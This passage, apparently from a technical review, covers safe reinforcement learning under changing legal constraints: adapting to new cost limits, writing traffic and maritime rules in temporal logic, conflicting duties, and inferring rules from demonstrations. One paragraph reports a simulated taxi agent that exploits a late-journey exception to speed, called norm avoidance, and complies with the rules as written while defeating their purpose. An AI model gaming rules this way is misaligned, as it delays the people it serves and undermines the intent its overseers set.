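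An engineer would do better to enforce a rule like the ban on turning at a red light with a run-time filter that removes the forbidden action than to penalize the action. A constrained MDP can still handle quantities for which the law sets an average or an allowance.

### Changing the limit after training

Retraining for every new limit is slow, and a regulator may change a limit several times during the life of a policy. Chemingui and colleagues avoid retraining by preparing two policies from the same recorded data. One policy maximises reward and ignores cost, while the other minimises cost and ignores reward. Training also produces two estimates for any action: the future reward, and the future cost if the agent takes the action and is careful from then on. At each step, their method, constraint-adaptive policy switching, does the following:

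1. It asks both policies for an action.
2. It adds each action's estimated future cost to the cost incurred so far and rejects the action if the sum exceeds the limit.
3. It takes the remaining action with the higher estimated reward. If neither action passes, it takes the one with the lower estimated cost.

Suppose the limit is 10, the agent has already incurred a cost of 6, and the estimated future costs are 5 for the fast action and 2 for the careful one. The fast action would bring the total to 11, so the agent takes the careful one. If the regulator raises the limit to 12, the agent takes the fast action without retraining.

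Chemingui and colleagues prove that, if the cost estimates are perfect, the expected total cost exceeds the limit (or the lowest achievable cost, if that is higher) by at most an allowance for chance. This allowance is the number of remaining steps times ε, the largest difference that chance in a single step can make to the lowest achievable future cost. It is zero if actions have fully predictable results. In a run of 1,000 steps, an ε of 0.01 adds 10 to the bound.

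They tested the method on 38 simulated robot and driving tasks. The main comparison was with the constrained decision transformer, a sequence model that takes the desired total cost as an input. It was the only other method in their test that accepts a new limit after training. The table shows the number of tasks in which the average cost stayed within the limit. The higher limit in each pair applies to the 21 tasks from the Safety-Gymnasium collection, and the lower one to the rest.

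| Cost limits | Policy switching | Constrained decision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 10 | 18 of 38 | 11 of 38 |
| 10 and 20 | 28 of 38 | 16 of 38 |
| 20 and 40 | 33 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| 40 and 80 | 33 of 38 | 25 of 38 |

In the main test, which averaged results over three limits per task, policy switching was safe in 34 tasks and the transformer in 19. Policy switching failed in more than half of the tasks at the tightest limits, which matter more because regulators often change a rule to tighten it. Chemingui and colleagues point out that the benchmark's designers intended it for higher limits. "Safe" refers to an average over runs, so individual runs could exceed the limit even in the successful tasks.

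The recorded data also restrict how far a limit can move. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that the transformer's actual cost closely followed the requested cost and stayed below it, and calls this interpolation. A simpler policy, which copied the data and received the limit as an input, handled limits within the range of the data. When the limit exceeded the highest cost in the data, this policy's cost rose sharply in one task and its reward fell in the others.

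Other researchers have trained a single policy for a range of limits. *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) does so for agents that learn by interacting with a simulator. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a version for recorded data, the constraint-conditioned actor-critic, which also handles situations the data do not cover. According to the same paper, policies learned from recorded data are often unsafe or too cautious, largely because a policy's cost is hard to estimate without running it. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds an automatically adjusted cost penalty to a sequence model and reports a better balance of return and cost than earlier methods on the benchmark that Chemingui and colleagues used.

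All of these methods let the operator change the limit in a rule, but not the quantity being limited. For example, a policy trained with a constraint on nitrogen can follow a new nitrogen limit, but not a limit on phosphorus where there was none before.

### Changing what counts as a cost

Girstl and colleagues address that second kind of change. An ordinary estimate of future cost mixes two kinds of knowledge: where the agent is likely to go, and what each place costs. A successor representation stores the first kind separately. For each state and action, it records how often the agent can expect to visit every other state afterwards, with later visits discounted. The expected future cost is then a sum over states s′:

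K(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′) · c(s′)

where M is the expected number of visits. Suppose that turning left at some junction leads to an expected 2 visits to School Street and 0.5 to Market Street. If driving on School Street costs 1 per visit, the turn has an expected cost of 2. If the council moves the restriction to Market Street, the expected cost becomes 0.5, and the agent has nothing new to learn about the road network.

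When there are too many states to list, the method describes each state and action by a set of learned features. M then predicts future features, and a set of weights converts features into costs. When the rule changes, the engineer needs only enough examples of the new costs to fit new weights. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected reward minus λ times expected cost.

Girstl and colleagues trained an agent to cross a room while avoiding a diamond-shaped area, where each step cost 1, with a cost limit of 5. They then replaced the diamond with a larger square. In a harder test, they inverted the costly and free areas, so that nearly all the space the agent had learned to use became costly and it had to cross the area it had learned to avoid. The agent found acceptable routes in both tests.

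Refitting the cost weights accounted for much of the adaptation, but it is not always enough. Girstl and colleagues say that λ may also need retuning, because a new arrangement of costs generally changes how strong a penalty the agent needs, as the worked example shows. M also describes where the old policy would go, so it becomes misleading when the new rule requires very different routes. Training the whole network further helped agents whose features had been pretrained on random observations from the entire room. It sometimes made agents without that pretraining perform worse, probably because they had little experience of areas that used to be off limits.

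The method has so far worked only in small mazes with four possible moves. In a maze of three rooms, the agent reached the goal within the cost limit in just over 30% of attempts. The other algorithms did worse, but Girstl and colleagues tuned their own method and ran most of the others with default settings. They expect difficulty in complex environments, where it is hard to find features whose weighted sum predicts costs.

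### Learning in the target within the limit

Retuning a price in the target exceeds the limit for a while, as the worked example showed. Ni and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, ask how an agent can improve in a new task while every policy it runs there respects the limit. Their answer depends on three assumptions:

- The agent can practise freely in simulators of many tasks, and breaking a limit there does no harm.
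- The new task comes from the same distribution as the practice tasks.
- At least one policy respects the limit in every possible task, with a margin of at least ξ.

In training, the algorithm samples tasks and keeps a small representative set, chosen so that nearly any new task will closely resemble one of them. It computes a near-optimal policy for each representative task and one safe policy that works in all of them. In the new task, it proceeds as follows:

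1. Start by running only the safe policy.
2. Choose the near-optimal policy with the highest predicted reward as the candidate.
3. Before each run, pick the candidate with probability α and the safe policy otherwise. At first, α is zero.
4. Compare the average reward and cost so far with the values predicted in training. If they differ by more than chance would explain, discard the candidate, return α to zero and try the next one.
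5. If they agree for long enough, raise α and continue.

Ni and Kamgarpour prove that, with high probability, every mixture the algorithm runs respects the limit and the final policy is close to the best one for the task. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the number of interactions needed in the new task grows in proportion to

N / (ξ² ε² (1 − γ)⁵)

where ε is the permitted shortfall from the best return and N is the number of representative tasks needed to cover the distribution. The best comparable method without practice tasks has S²A in place of N, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and a sixth power in place of the fifth. For a grid of 49 cells with four moves, S²A is 9,604. Practice therefore helps greatly if the tasks are similar. If they differ in many independent ways, N becomes enormous and practice helps little. Halving the safety margin quadruples the data needed.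 They also prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm can need substantially less data.

In their experiment, an agent crossed a 7×7 grid while limiting its time in unsafe cells. The tasks differed only in how often the agent's moves went astray. All the methods they compared stayed within the limit, and theirs lost about half as much reward during learning as the next best. A policy that was safe in every task was unusually easy to find, because any policy that is safe when moves go astray most often is also safe when they do so less often.

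The guarantee applies to expected cost, so an individual run may use a policy that breaks the limit while the algorithm is still testing a candidate, as long as the safe policy's lower cost in other runs makes up for it. That could be acceptable for a farm's average water use over many seasons but not for a ban on turning at a red light. A prohibition written as a cost limit of zero also doesn't fit the third assumption, because no policy can have a cost below zero by a margin.

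Contradictory laws, such as those on which side of the road to drive on, violate that assumption more fundamentally unless the policy receives the rule as an input. A new statute may also create a task unlike any in the training distribution. Ni and Kamgarpour leave such shifts to future work.

### Constraints that tighten with conditions

A fixed threshold can become unsafe even when the law stays the same. A gap between cars that is adequate in light traffic may be too short in heavy traffic. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, Tomashevskiy (2026) treats the goal, such as avoiding collisions, as permanent and recalculates the thresholds as conditions change.

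The test was a simulated car merging onto a motorway while traffic density, the aggressiveness of other drivers and sensor noise varied. A forecast of these conditions sets the minimum gaps, the minimum time to collision and the maximum closing speed. The thresholds tighten further if conditions seem likely to change faster than the agent has recently managed to adapt. A third mechanism spreads the remaining cost allowance over the remaining steps:

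cost allowed now = (B / N) / (1 + αR + β · max(0, ρ − 1))

B is the unspent part of the cost limit and N is now the number of steps left. R is the predicted risk, ρ compares the speed of change with the agent's capacity to adapt, and α and β are adjustable weights. With 10 units left for 50 steps, the car may incur a cost of 0.2 per step in calm conditions. If the predicted risk doubles the denominator, the car may incur only 0.1 per step. The denominator is never below 1, so a forecast can reduce the allowance but not raise it above an even share of what is left.

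The table gives averages over 30 runs under the strongest changes in conditions.

| Method | Violations | Reward | Clearance from other vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 165.10 | 177.56 | 1,857 |
| Fixed constraints | 4.76 | 119.48 | 2,024 |
| Adaptive constraints | 1.55 | 109.70 | 1,913 |

Adding constraints produced most of the improvement. Making them adaptive removed two-thirds of the remaining violations and lowered the reward by another 8%. Stricter fixed thresholds might have done the same, but Tomashevskiy did not test them. The clearance figures suggest otherwise, because the adaptive car kept less distance overall than the fixed one and still committed fewer violations. It seems to have been more cautious when the risk of a violation was higher.

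The program based its forecasts on current traffic conditions read directly from the simulator, an advantage a real car would lack. Tomashevskiy acknowledges that wrong forecasts can produce wrong thresholds. If the threshold is tightened so much that no gap in dense traffic meets it, the car is not permitted to merge and must fall back on a cautious default action. The safety argument then holds only if that action is itself safe.

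## Turning written rules into specifications a machine can check

A constrained MDP keeps a rule separate from the reward, but it still needs a program to detect breaches. The Tartu project and CARLA each had a detector for running a red light, and the two gave different results for most of the violations that Sisask and colleagues inspected. The words "do not run red lights" gave no way to predict this. If engineers write each rule as a formula and define its terms separately, a lawyer or another engineer can find and change those definitions.

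### From a legal text to a formula

Huang, Mair and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning*, wrote a formula for the no-overtaking signs on German motorways. The work involves five steps:

1. Choose the provisions. The German Road Traffic Regulation (StVO) has separate provisions on keeping right, on overtaking on the left, and on signs that forbid overtaking. All three bear on the rule.
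2. Define the terms as predicates, which are statements that a program can evaluate as true or false from measurements. This rule needs two: that a no-overtaking sign applies, and that the car is in the rightmost lane.
3. Write the formula. At all times, if a no-overtaking sign applies, the car is in the rightmost lane.
4. Set the thresholds. Someone has to decide, for example, how much of the car must be inside the lane.
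5. Test the formula on recorded behaviour. Huang and colleagues used highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorway traffic.

Huang and colleagues' formula is stricter than the ban on overtaking, because it keeps the car out of the left lane even when there is nobody to overtake. The highD recordings can't show how often ordinary drivers would break this stricter rule at a no-overtaking sign, because they contain no such signs. Huang and colleagues inserted one into each of 100 scenarios, so the recorded drivers were not responding to it.

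*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) uses "codification" for writing a rule as a formula and "concretisation" for defining the formula's terms so that they can be measured. Either can change without the other when a policy moves. For example, two countries may both require a "safe distance" but measure it differently.

### Temporal logic and the robustness value

Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about when something must hold. "Always" requires a condition at every moment, and "eventually within 10 seconds" requires it at least once in the next 10 seconds. Signal temporal logic applies such statements to measured quantities, such as speed and distance. It can therefore also give a robustness value, a number saying by how much a recording satisfies a rule (if positive) or violates it (if negative). Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2026), in *Falsification-driven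 reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, use the standard definition, which works outwards from the simplest parts of a formula:

- A comparison scores its margin. "Speed at most 50" scores 50 minus the speed.
- "Not A" scores the negative of A.
- "A and B" scores the smaller of the two values, and "A or B" the larger.
- "Always A" scores the smallest value of A over the period.
- "Eventually within a given time, A" scores the largest value of A in that time.
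- "If A, then B" means "not A, or B", so it scores the larger of −A and B.

Suppose a car's speed at three successive moments is 45, 48 and 52 km/h. Under a limit of 50, the margins are 5, 2 and −2, so "always at most 50" scores −2. Under a limit of 30, the margins are −15, −18 and −22, so "always at most 30" scores −22. "Eventually at most 50" scores 5 because the car started 5 km/h below that limit.

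The robustness value gives a learning program more information than a yes or no, since slowing from 52 to 35 km/h in a 30 zone raises the value even though the car is still speeding. But when used as a reward, it also favours driving at 20 km/h over driving at 29. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by capping the value at zero. Every legal speed then scores the same, and the agent can choose among them for other reasons.

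If a rule combines a distance in metres with an angle in degrees, the quantity with the larger numbers can hide changes in the other. Müller and colleagues convert everything to seconds by dividing each distance by the ship's top speed and each change of course by its fastest rate of turn.

A policy can also satisfy a rule of the form "if A, then B" simply because A never occurs. The no-overtaking formula, for example, holds on any road without signs, whatever the car does. This is called vacuous satisfaction, and a compliance rate that includes it can be high even if the policy never learned the rule.

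### Three ways in which laws differ

With rules in this form, an engineer can work out which part of a specification has to change when a policy crosses a border.

| What differs | Example | Change to the specification | What the trained policy needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number | A speed limit of 30 instead of 50 km/h | A new value in the same formula | Practice at various limits, with the limit as an input |
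| The formula | Turning on red banned, or allowed after stopping if the way is clear | New logic, mostly with existing predicates | Practice at the manoeuvre, and an input showing which rule applies |
| A concept | Box junctions | A new predicate, with a detector or map data behind it | A new input, and training that uses it |

A number is the easiest part of the specification to change. Once someone enters the new limit, the program that scored the recording above at −2 can score it at −22. The policy is harder to change if it trained under only one limit.

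The two rules on turning right at a red light (where traffic drives on the right) look like this:

- Ban: always, if the light is red, the car is not turning right.
- Permission: always, if the light is red and the car is turning right, then the car has stopped first and the crossing road is clear.

Any drive that obeys a ban on turning at a red light is also legal where the turn is allowed, so a policy trained under the ban stays legal there. But deleting the ban from the specification would not make the policy good at the turn, because it was not trained to judge gaps in the crossing traffic at a red light. If a policy trained where the turn is allowed moves to a place that bans it, an engineer can block the turn with a filter and may not need to retrain the policy.

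A box junction is an area of criss-crossed yellow lines that drivers in the UK generally may not enter unless their exit is clear. A specification from a country without box junctions has no predicate for being in the box, and the policy's inputs may not include the yellow lines. Changing the specification's numbers or logic cannot supply what is missing. Researchers had the same problem when extending rules from motorways to towns. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) adds to an existing logic so that it can describe junctions.

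The same traffic law can differ between countries in more than one way. France lowers its motorway speed limit from 130 to 110 km/h in rain, so the specification for a car arriving from a country with a single fixed limit needs both a new speed value and a predicate for rain.

### The German motorway rules

Several groups have formalised German traffic law. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) reports that researchers have written motorway and intersection rules in temporal logic, drawing on German law and the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, an international treaty. A larger project, described in *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023), involved a vehicle manufacturer, a law firm and a software company, and produced 111 formalised rules for motorway driving.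 The team clarified the legal terms where it could, defined basic concepts such as "vehicle" and "in front of", and built the rules from those concepts. It then turned some of the rules into working checks and ran them on simulated traffic.

Huang and colleagues trained a driving system on three rules. Besides the no-overtaking rule, these were:

- Safe distance. If another vehicle is ahead in the same lane, the car must stay far enough back to avoid a collision even if that vehicle stops suddenly. If the other vehicle has just cut in, the car has a set time to restore the distance.
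- Passing on the right. The car must not drive faster than a vehicle in a lane to its left, unless that vehicle is in a queue, slow-moving traffic or congestion and the car passes only slightly faster.

The paper's formula for passing on the right leaves out the words "only slightly faster", so it would accept a car that passes a traffic jam at full speed. It also omits the exceptions for ramps and broad lane markings, because the paper's recordings contain neither. This doesn't affect the results on those recordings, but on a road with ramps the formula would report some legal passes as violations.

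Their system uses the robustness value as a reward, along with a reward for progress. Many reinforcement learning methods train one network to choose actions and another, the critic, to estimate future reward. Huang and colleagues replaced the network that chooses actions with a conventional motion planner, which proposes feasible paths for the next two seconds. The critic estimates how well the car will comply after that. This estimate matters when, for instance, a car is overtaking a long truck as it approaches a no-overtaking sign. The car complies until it reaches the sign, but by then it may have no room to move back into its lane.

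The critic's estimates began to fall about 70 metres before a sign placed 300 metres along the road, and earlier in the left lane than in the right. A check without learning reacted 50 metres before the sign. The critic may have reacted earlier partly because it receives the distance to a sign from up to 100 metres away, while the check had a range of 50 metres. The critic's estimates for passing on the right remained unstable, probably because that rule depends on how several vehicles interact. Huang and colleagues report learning curves and maps of the critic's estimates but not how often the car broke each rule, so the effect on compliance is unknown.

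The three rules are ranked, with safe distance first and passing on the right last, but each has a separately trained critic. A planner that uses all three critics needs weights to combine them. A large enough gain on the least important rule can then outweigh a loss on the most important one, which a ranking is supposed to prevent.

### Collision rules for ships

The International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, or COLREGs, suit this approach because the duties they give two ships are fairly specific. An international safety code adopted in 2026 also requires autonomous ships to follow them. For two power-driven ships on the open sea, the COLREGs define three kinds of encounter with a risk of collision: crossing, head-on and overtaking. A ship that must give way has to change course noticeably, and one that must stand on has to keep its course and speed.

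Müller and colleagues adapted a formalisation from *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (2024). For a ship that must give way, the formula requires that, always, if an encounter has lasted 60 seconds, then

- eventually within the next 75 seconds, the ship has turned by at least 20°, and
- eventually within the next 150 seconds, the ship is no longer on a collision course.

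In crossing and head-on encounters, the turn must be to starboard (right). The predicate for an encounter requires that the other ship is in a certain direction, that its heading is within a certain range, and that the two ships are on course to come too close within 420 seconds. Ships are too close if circles with a radius of 900 metres around each ship overlap.

The thresholds come from knowledge of navigation on the open sea. The same collision rules apply in a busy strait, but ships there may have to pass within 1,800 metres of one another all day, so a program with these thresholds would detect encounters constantly. A new operational setting can therefore require new thresholds even if the law stays the same.

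Checking the formula on a recording is easier than checking it at sea, where the program does not know what the other ship will do. *Staying on Spec* (2026), which monitors these rules in real time, uses data to calculate all the states the other ship could reach.

### Training on violations

A policy that trains on random traffic may rarely encounter situations in which a rule applies. Müller and colleagues therefore search for situations in which the current policy breaks the rule, a technique called falsification, and train on those. Each round has four steps:

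1. Place the two ships at random and choose a goal for the ship under test.
2. Search for movements of the other ship that lead to a violation. If the two ships never have an encounter, the search moves them closer to one. Once they do, it lowers the robustness value of the required manoeuvre. The other ship has to follow the rules itself, so that any violation is the policy's fault.
3. Add the result to a pool of training situations, which drops the oldest ones when it is full.
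4. Train the policy on situations drawn from the pool, with a penalty for each violation.

The experiment compared three search algorithms with ordinary training on random encounters, and tested each resulting policy on 10,000 random situations and 10,000 difficult ones from the pools that the searches had produced. The table gives averages over ten training runs, with a range where the three search algorithms differ.

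| Measure | Random situations, ordinary training | Random situations, trained on violations | Difficult situations, ordinary training | Difficult situations, trained on violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situations in which the rule applied | 21.0% | 33.1–37.6% | 66.1% | 47.1–49.8% |
| Compliance in all situations | 95.7% | 96.3–96.6% | 57.6% | 86.7–86.8% |
| Compliance where the rule applied | 78.3% | 89.2–90.0% | 35.9% | 71.7–73.3% |

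The overall compliance rates in random situations are nearly identical because they count situations where the rule didn't apply as compliant. In the random situations where it did apply, training on violations cut the failure rate from about 22% to 10 or 11%. This is better evidence for the method than the larger gain in difficult situations, because the new policies had trained on the pools those situations came from.

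In random situations, however, the new policies reached their goal only 44 to 47% of the time, compared with 75.1% for the policy with ordinary training. The new policies made wider evasive turns, and a run lasts at most 20 minutes, so some ships may have run out of time. Müller and colleagues also tuned the training settings only for ordinary training. Even so, an operator could not use a ship that reaches its destination less than half the time, or one that breaks a collision rule in a tenth of encounters. Müller and colleagues suggest adding a safeguard that corrects non-compliant actions.

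The search needs only a policy, a simulator and a formula, so an engineer can enter the rules or thresholds of a new setting and look for violations before deciding whether to retrain.

### When two duties conflict

Müller and colleagues used only two ships because the COLREGs describe duties between pairs of ships. With a third ship, the duties can contradict each other. Lercher and colleagues describe a ship that must keep its course and speed because another ship is overtaking it, but must also turn to starboard because a third is crossing its path. The COLREGs put avoiding a collision above the rules for encounters, but don't specify which of these two duties takes priority.

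Traffic rules can conflict and leave a driver with no legal option, a situation that *What criminal and civil law tells us about Safe RL techniques* (Ashton, 2021) compares to deadlock in computer science. The driver still breaks the law, although a court might accept necessity as a defence. To look for such conflicts in advance, *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes turning each traffic rule into a timed automaton, a diagram of states and transitions with clocks, and running several together to see where they clash.

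Engineers often handle conflicts between rules with a rulebook, which ranks the rules so that a car may cross a lane marking to avoid a collision but may not cause a collision to avoid crossing a lane marking. A full ranking must order every pair of rules, but the law often doesn't establish which of two rules takes priority. Lercher and colleagues therefore allow some pairs to remain unranked. They define one action as at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on a more important rule.

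Suppose two robots meet head-on in a narrow corridor. Above all, they must avoid a collision. They must also keep a set distance apart and stay inside a marked area, and neither rule outranks the other. If a robot can't do both, it may either pass too close inside the area or leave the area to keep its distance. If the regulator later ranks distance above the marked area, only leaving the area remains legal.

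Lercher and colleagues prove that adding a ranking in this way can remove legal outcomes but never create new ones. A regulator can therefore clarify the law, and a manufacturer can settle what the law leaves open, without making any illegal outcome legal. A weighted sum lacks this guarantee because changing one weight can change behaviour in ways that are hard to predict. If new priorities contradict existing ones, the ranking contains a cycle, which the method detects.

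They tested a planner based on this approach in seven encounters with two to four ships. They showed that each violation occurred either because a duty of higher or unranked priority forced it or because no available action would have satisfied the rule. The planner calculates the ships' movements directly, so the result does not show that a trained policy would learn the same priorities.

The guarantee also covers only changes in the law that don't legalize anything previously illegal. Lercher and colleagues argue that such changes are common, citing advice that regulators keep as much of the COLREGs as possible when adapting them for autonomous ships. The guarantee doesn't cover moving a car from New York City to Albany, because the move makes an illegal turn legal.

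### Exceptions and duties after a breach

The simplest way to handle an exception is to put it in the "if" part of the formula, as the safe-distance rule does for a vehicle that has just cut in. This becomes unwieldy when exceptions have their own exceptions. A formalisation of the overtaking rules in Queensland, Australia, instead keeps exceptions as separate rules with higher priority.

Duties that arise only after another rule is broken are also difficult to specify. For example, drivers must not hit other cars, but a driver who does must stop. Suppose a collision scores −5 and failing to stop scores −3. Because "A and B" takes the lower of the two scores, the combined score is −5 whether or not the driver stops. Training a policy on that score would not reward stopping after a collision, so the rules need separate scores.

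Deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, was developed for questions like these. In its notation, O(p) means "p is obligatory", P(p) means "p is permitted" and F(p) means "p is forbidden". Forbidding something is the same as requiring its opposite, and something is permitted if its opposite is not obligatory. O(p | q) means that p is obligatory if q is the case, so the driver's duty is O(stop | collision). This duty can hold even though the collision was forbidden.

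Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis, combines these operators with formal argumentation, which works out which arguments survive when some defeat others. One example is a ban on stopping in the road, F(stop | on road), for a self-driving taxi. The system contains models of the taxi company and of law enforcement, and each contributes arguments:

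- The company's argument "this is a taxi" defeats the ban.
- The company's argument "the taxi is not in service" defeats that exception.
- Law enforcement's argument "there is a parking space nearby" also defeats it.

The program accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects every argument that an accepted one attacks, then repeats this with the arguments that remain. If there is a parking space nearby, it rejects the taxi exception, so the ban applies again.

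During training, the agent receives −1 for each violation and estimates future violations separately from future reward. Among the actions with the fewest expected violations, it picks the one with the highest expected reward. In one example, stopping in the road has an expected reward of 100 and one expected violation, while driving on at 50 km/h to a parking space has an expected reward of 60 and none. The agent drives on because no reward can offset an additional expected violation, so the method needs no weight to balance reward against violations.

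In a simulated town of 10 by 10 squares, the taxi broke no rules and earned a reward of 77, close to the 79 that was the most it could earn legally. In another version, there was no penalty for time without a passenger, and the taxi learned to wait until evening, when an exception for late journeys let it exceed the speed limit. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. The taxi complied with every rule as written, but the exception was presumably not meant to encourage taxis to delay passengers.

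An operator can switch a rule on or off after training if the policy was trained with both settings, and the taxi responded correctly when its speed rule was switched this way. The operator cannot add a rule that was missing from training. The method can therefore handle a difference between two cities' formulas if the engineer knew about both before training.

### Laws about causes and intent

The speed limit and the red-light rule depend only on what a car does and the situation it is in. Many laws also depend on other factors, and Ashton sorts these laws by what a specification has to express.

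| Kind of law | Example | What the specification must express |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden state | Exceeding 30 mph in a town | A condition on the present |
| Forbidden state that the agent caused | A trading algorithm creating or contributing to a disorderly market | Causes |
| Forbidden conduct | Careless driving | Order in time |
| Conduct that leads to a forbidden state | Causing death by careless driving | Order in time and causes |
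| Steps towards an offence | Attempted murder | Order in time, probability and causes |
| Conduct with a forbidden purpose | Placing market orders in order to cancel them | All of these, and intent |

Temporal logic handles order in time, and extensions of it cover probability and causes. Ashton knew of no similar extension for intent.

He also concludes that the learner needs a memory, because the legality of an action can depend on earlier ones. For example, a car may be allowed to turn on red only after stopping, but once it starts to move, its speed no longer shows that it stopped. An engineer can add "has stopped" to the state, but doing so for every law about conduct could make the state very large. The learner also needs a model that predicts the results of its actions, and a causal model to separate what it caused from what would have happened anyway. Many reinforcement learning algorithms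 have neither, so a policy trained with one of them may suit a place that regulates only states and conduct, but not one that also regulates what the learner causes.

Laws that depend on intent are even harder to turn into specifications. Ashton defines direct intent as taking an action that foreseeably causes a result the agent wants. Two trading programs could place and cancel exactly the same orders, one because prices had changed and the other to mislead the market, and a formula evaluated only on the orders would give both the same score. Ashton suggests that a program for judging intent may need access to the learner's reward function or its estimates of the value of different states. Where such laws apply, whoever moves a policy may need to keep records of how it was trained.

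### Who settles a vague term

Careless driving is an offence in the UK, and British law also uses "careful" in its standard for self-driving cars. A list of formulas can identify some careless driving, such as following too closely, but a car could satisfy every formula and still drive carelessly in a way nobody had foreseen.

The formalisation of the 111 German rules handles vague terms by including two versions of each rule. One is true only when the driver has certainly complied, and the other only when the driver has certainly broken the rule. To use invented numbers, 60 metres might count as certainly a "sufficient" distance at some speed, and 20 metres as certainly too little. At 40 metres, neither version is true, and a person has to judge.

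An engineer training a policy can use the version of the rule that is met only when the car definitely complies. This keeps the car from driving in ways that are arguably illegal, but may make it slow or overly cautious. An investigator looking for offences can use the version that flags only definite violations, to avoid accusing drivers whose conduct was arguable.

Someone still has to set the two boundaries. In the German project, the law firm helped clarify the terms before anyone wrote a formula. Dagda and colleagues chose their own thresholds for the UK Highway Code. Lercher and colleagues divide the work between regulators, who set the priorities, and manufacturers, who fill the gaps. None of these choices is final, because a court can later decide that a threshold was wrong. Ashton notes that legal questions, unlike ethical ones, eventually get a binding answer, but the answer may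 come only after an accident and binds only within that court's jurisdiction.

An engineer who moves a specification from one country to another has to ask a local lawyer about every threshold that stands in for a vague term, even if both countries' rules use the same words. The engineer can only do this if the original team recorded which thresholds came from the law and which it chose itself.

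## Inferring rules from behaviour, and whether they transfer

The gap a driver should leave when merging onto a motorway depends on the traffic, the road and the weather. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses merging as an example of a constraint that is hard to write down because it changes with conditions and comes from experience. An engineer who can't look a rule up can try to infer it from recordings of people who follow it. The inferred rule may reproduce their behaviour perfectly in the source setting and still lead to the wrong action in the target setting.

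### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning takes an expert's recorded demonstrations and looks for a reward that would make the expert's behaviour optimal. An engineer can then train a new policy for that reward under new dynamics, so researchers have hoped that a reward would transfer better than a copied policy. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour ask whether a reward learned from one car in one city could be used to train a different car in another city.

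Many rewards fit the same demonstrations. A constant reward fits any behaviour, because it makes every policy optimal. Researchers usually exclude such answers by assuming that the expert maximises reward plus a bonus for acting randomly (entropy regularisation). Such an expert chooses better actions more often but not always, so the frequency of each action shows how much better it is than the alternatives. But even with unlimited data, demonstrations in one MDP determine the reward only up to potential-based shaping.

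Shaping does not change the best policy in the MDP where it was calculated. But inverse reinforcement learning produces a reward for each state and action, so the shaping term appears as an average over the possible next states:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The source's transition probabilities T are now part of the learned reward. The light building from the heating example illustrates this, again with γ = 0.9, where Φ is 1 for a warm room and 0 for a cold one.

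| Room now | Heater | True reward | Shaping term, light building | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cold | on | −0.4 | +0.9 | 0.5 |
| cold | off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| warm | on | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| warm | off | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The learned reward gives 0.5 for every hour of heating and nothing for warmth. It predicts the same behaviour in the light building as the true reward, so no amount of data from there can rule it out. In the heavy building, the policy that maximises it still heats all the time, although heating only when the room is cold is better.

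### Demonstrations under different dynamics

An expert in the heavy building would usually turn the heater off once the room was warm, which a reward for heating cannot explain. Demonstrations from both buildings therefore rule that reward out. Demonstrations from two experts with the same reward but different dynamics identify the reward up to a constant, provided that no shaping term other than a constant fits both. The two buildings meet this condition.

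Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that meeting this condition is not enough when data are limited. In their example, an agent moves between two states and earns a reward of 1 in state 1. Experts are observed in two environments. In one, actions have no effect on where the agent goes, and in the other, one action in one state has a slight effect. Both experts therefore act almost at random, and a reward with the opposite sign, −1 in state 1, explains their behaviour nearly as well as the true reward. In a third environment, where the agent can choose to stay in state 1, a policy trained on the reversed reward tends to leave.

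They measure instead how different the two sets of dynamics are, using an angle θ between the two families of shaping terms. If each expert is within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward, a policy trained on that reward falls short of the best policy, under any dynamics, by at most

ε = ε̂ / (k · sin²(θ/2))

where k depends on the task. When θ is small, halving it makes the bound about four times as large. The bound can also grow exponentially with the effective horizon under the usual randomness bonus, so it is more useful for deciding where to collect demonstrations than for predicting the error. In a grid world, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour learned a reward from one expert in a north wind and another in an east wind. It transferred better to a south wind, and to a windless grid with rearranged controls, when the training winds were stronger and θ was therefore larger.

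### Choosing which dynamics to observe

Demonstrations take skilled people's time, while changing the friction in a simulator costs almost nothing. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore let the learner choose the dynamics in which the expert demonstrates next. Their method has two phases:

1. Warm-up. The expert demonstrates under each available set of dynamics in turn, until the estimate of the reward is reliable enough to guide the choice.
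2. Active selection. For each set of dynamics, the program calculates how strongly the best policy there depends on the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. It requests a demonstration where this dependence is greatest, updates the estimate and repeats.

After n rounds with m demonstrations each, the learned reward's largest shortfall across the available dynamics is, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, at most

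d⋆ · d_U / (n · m)

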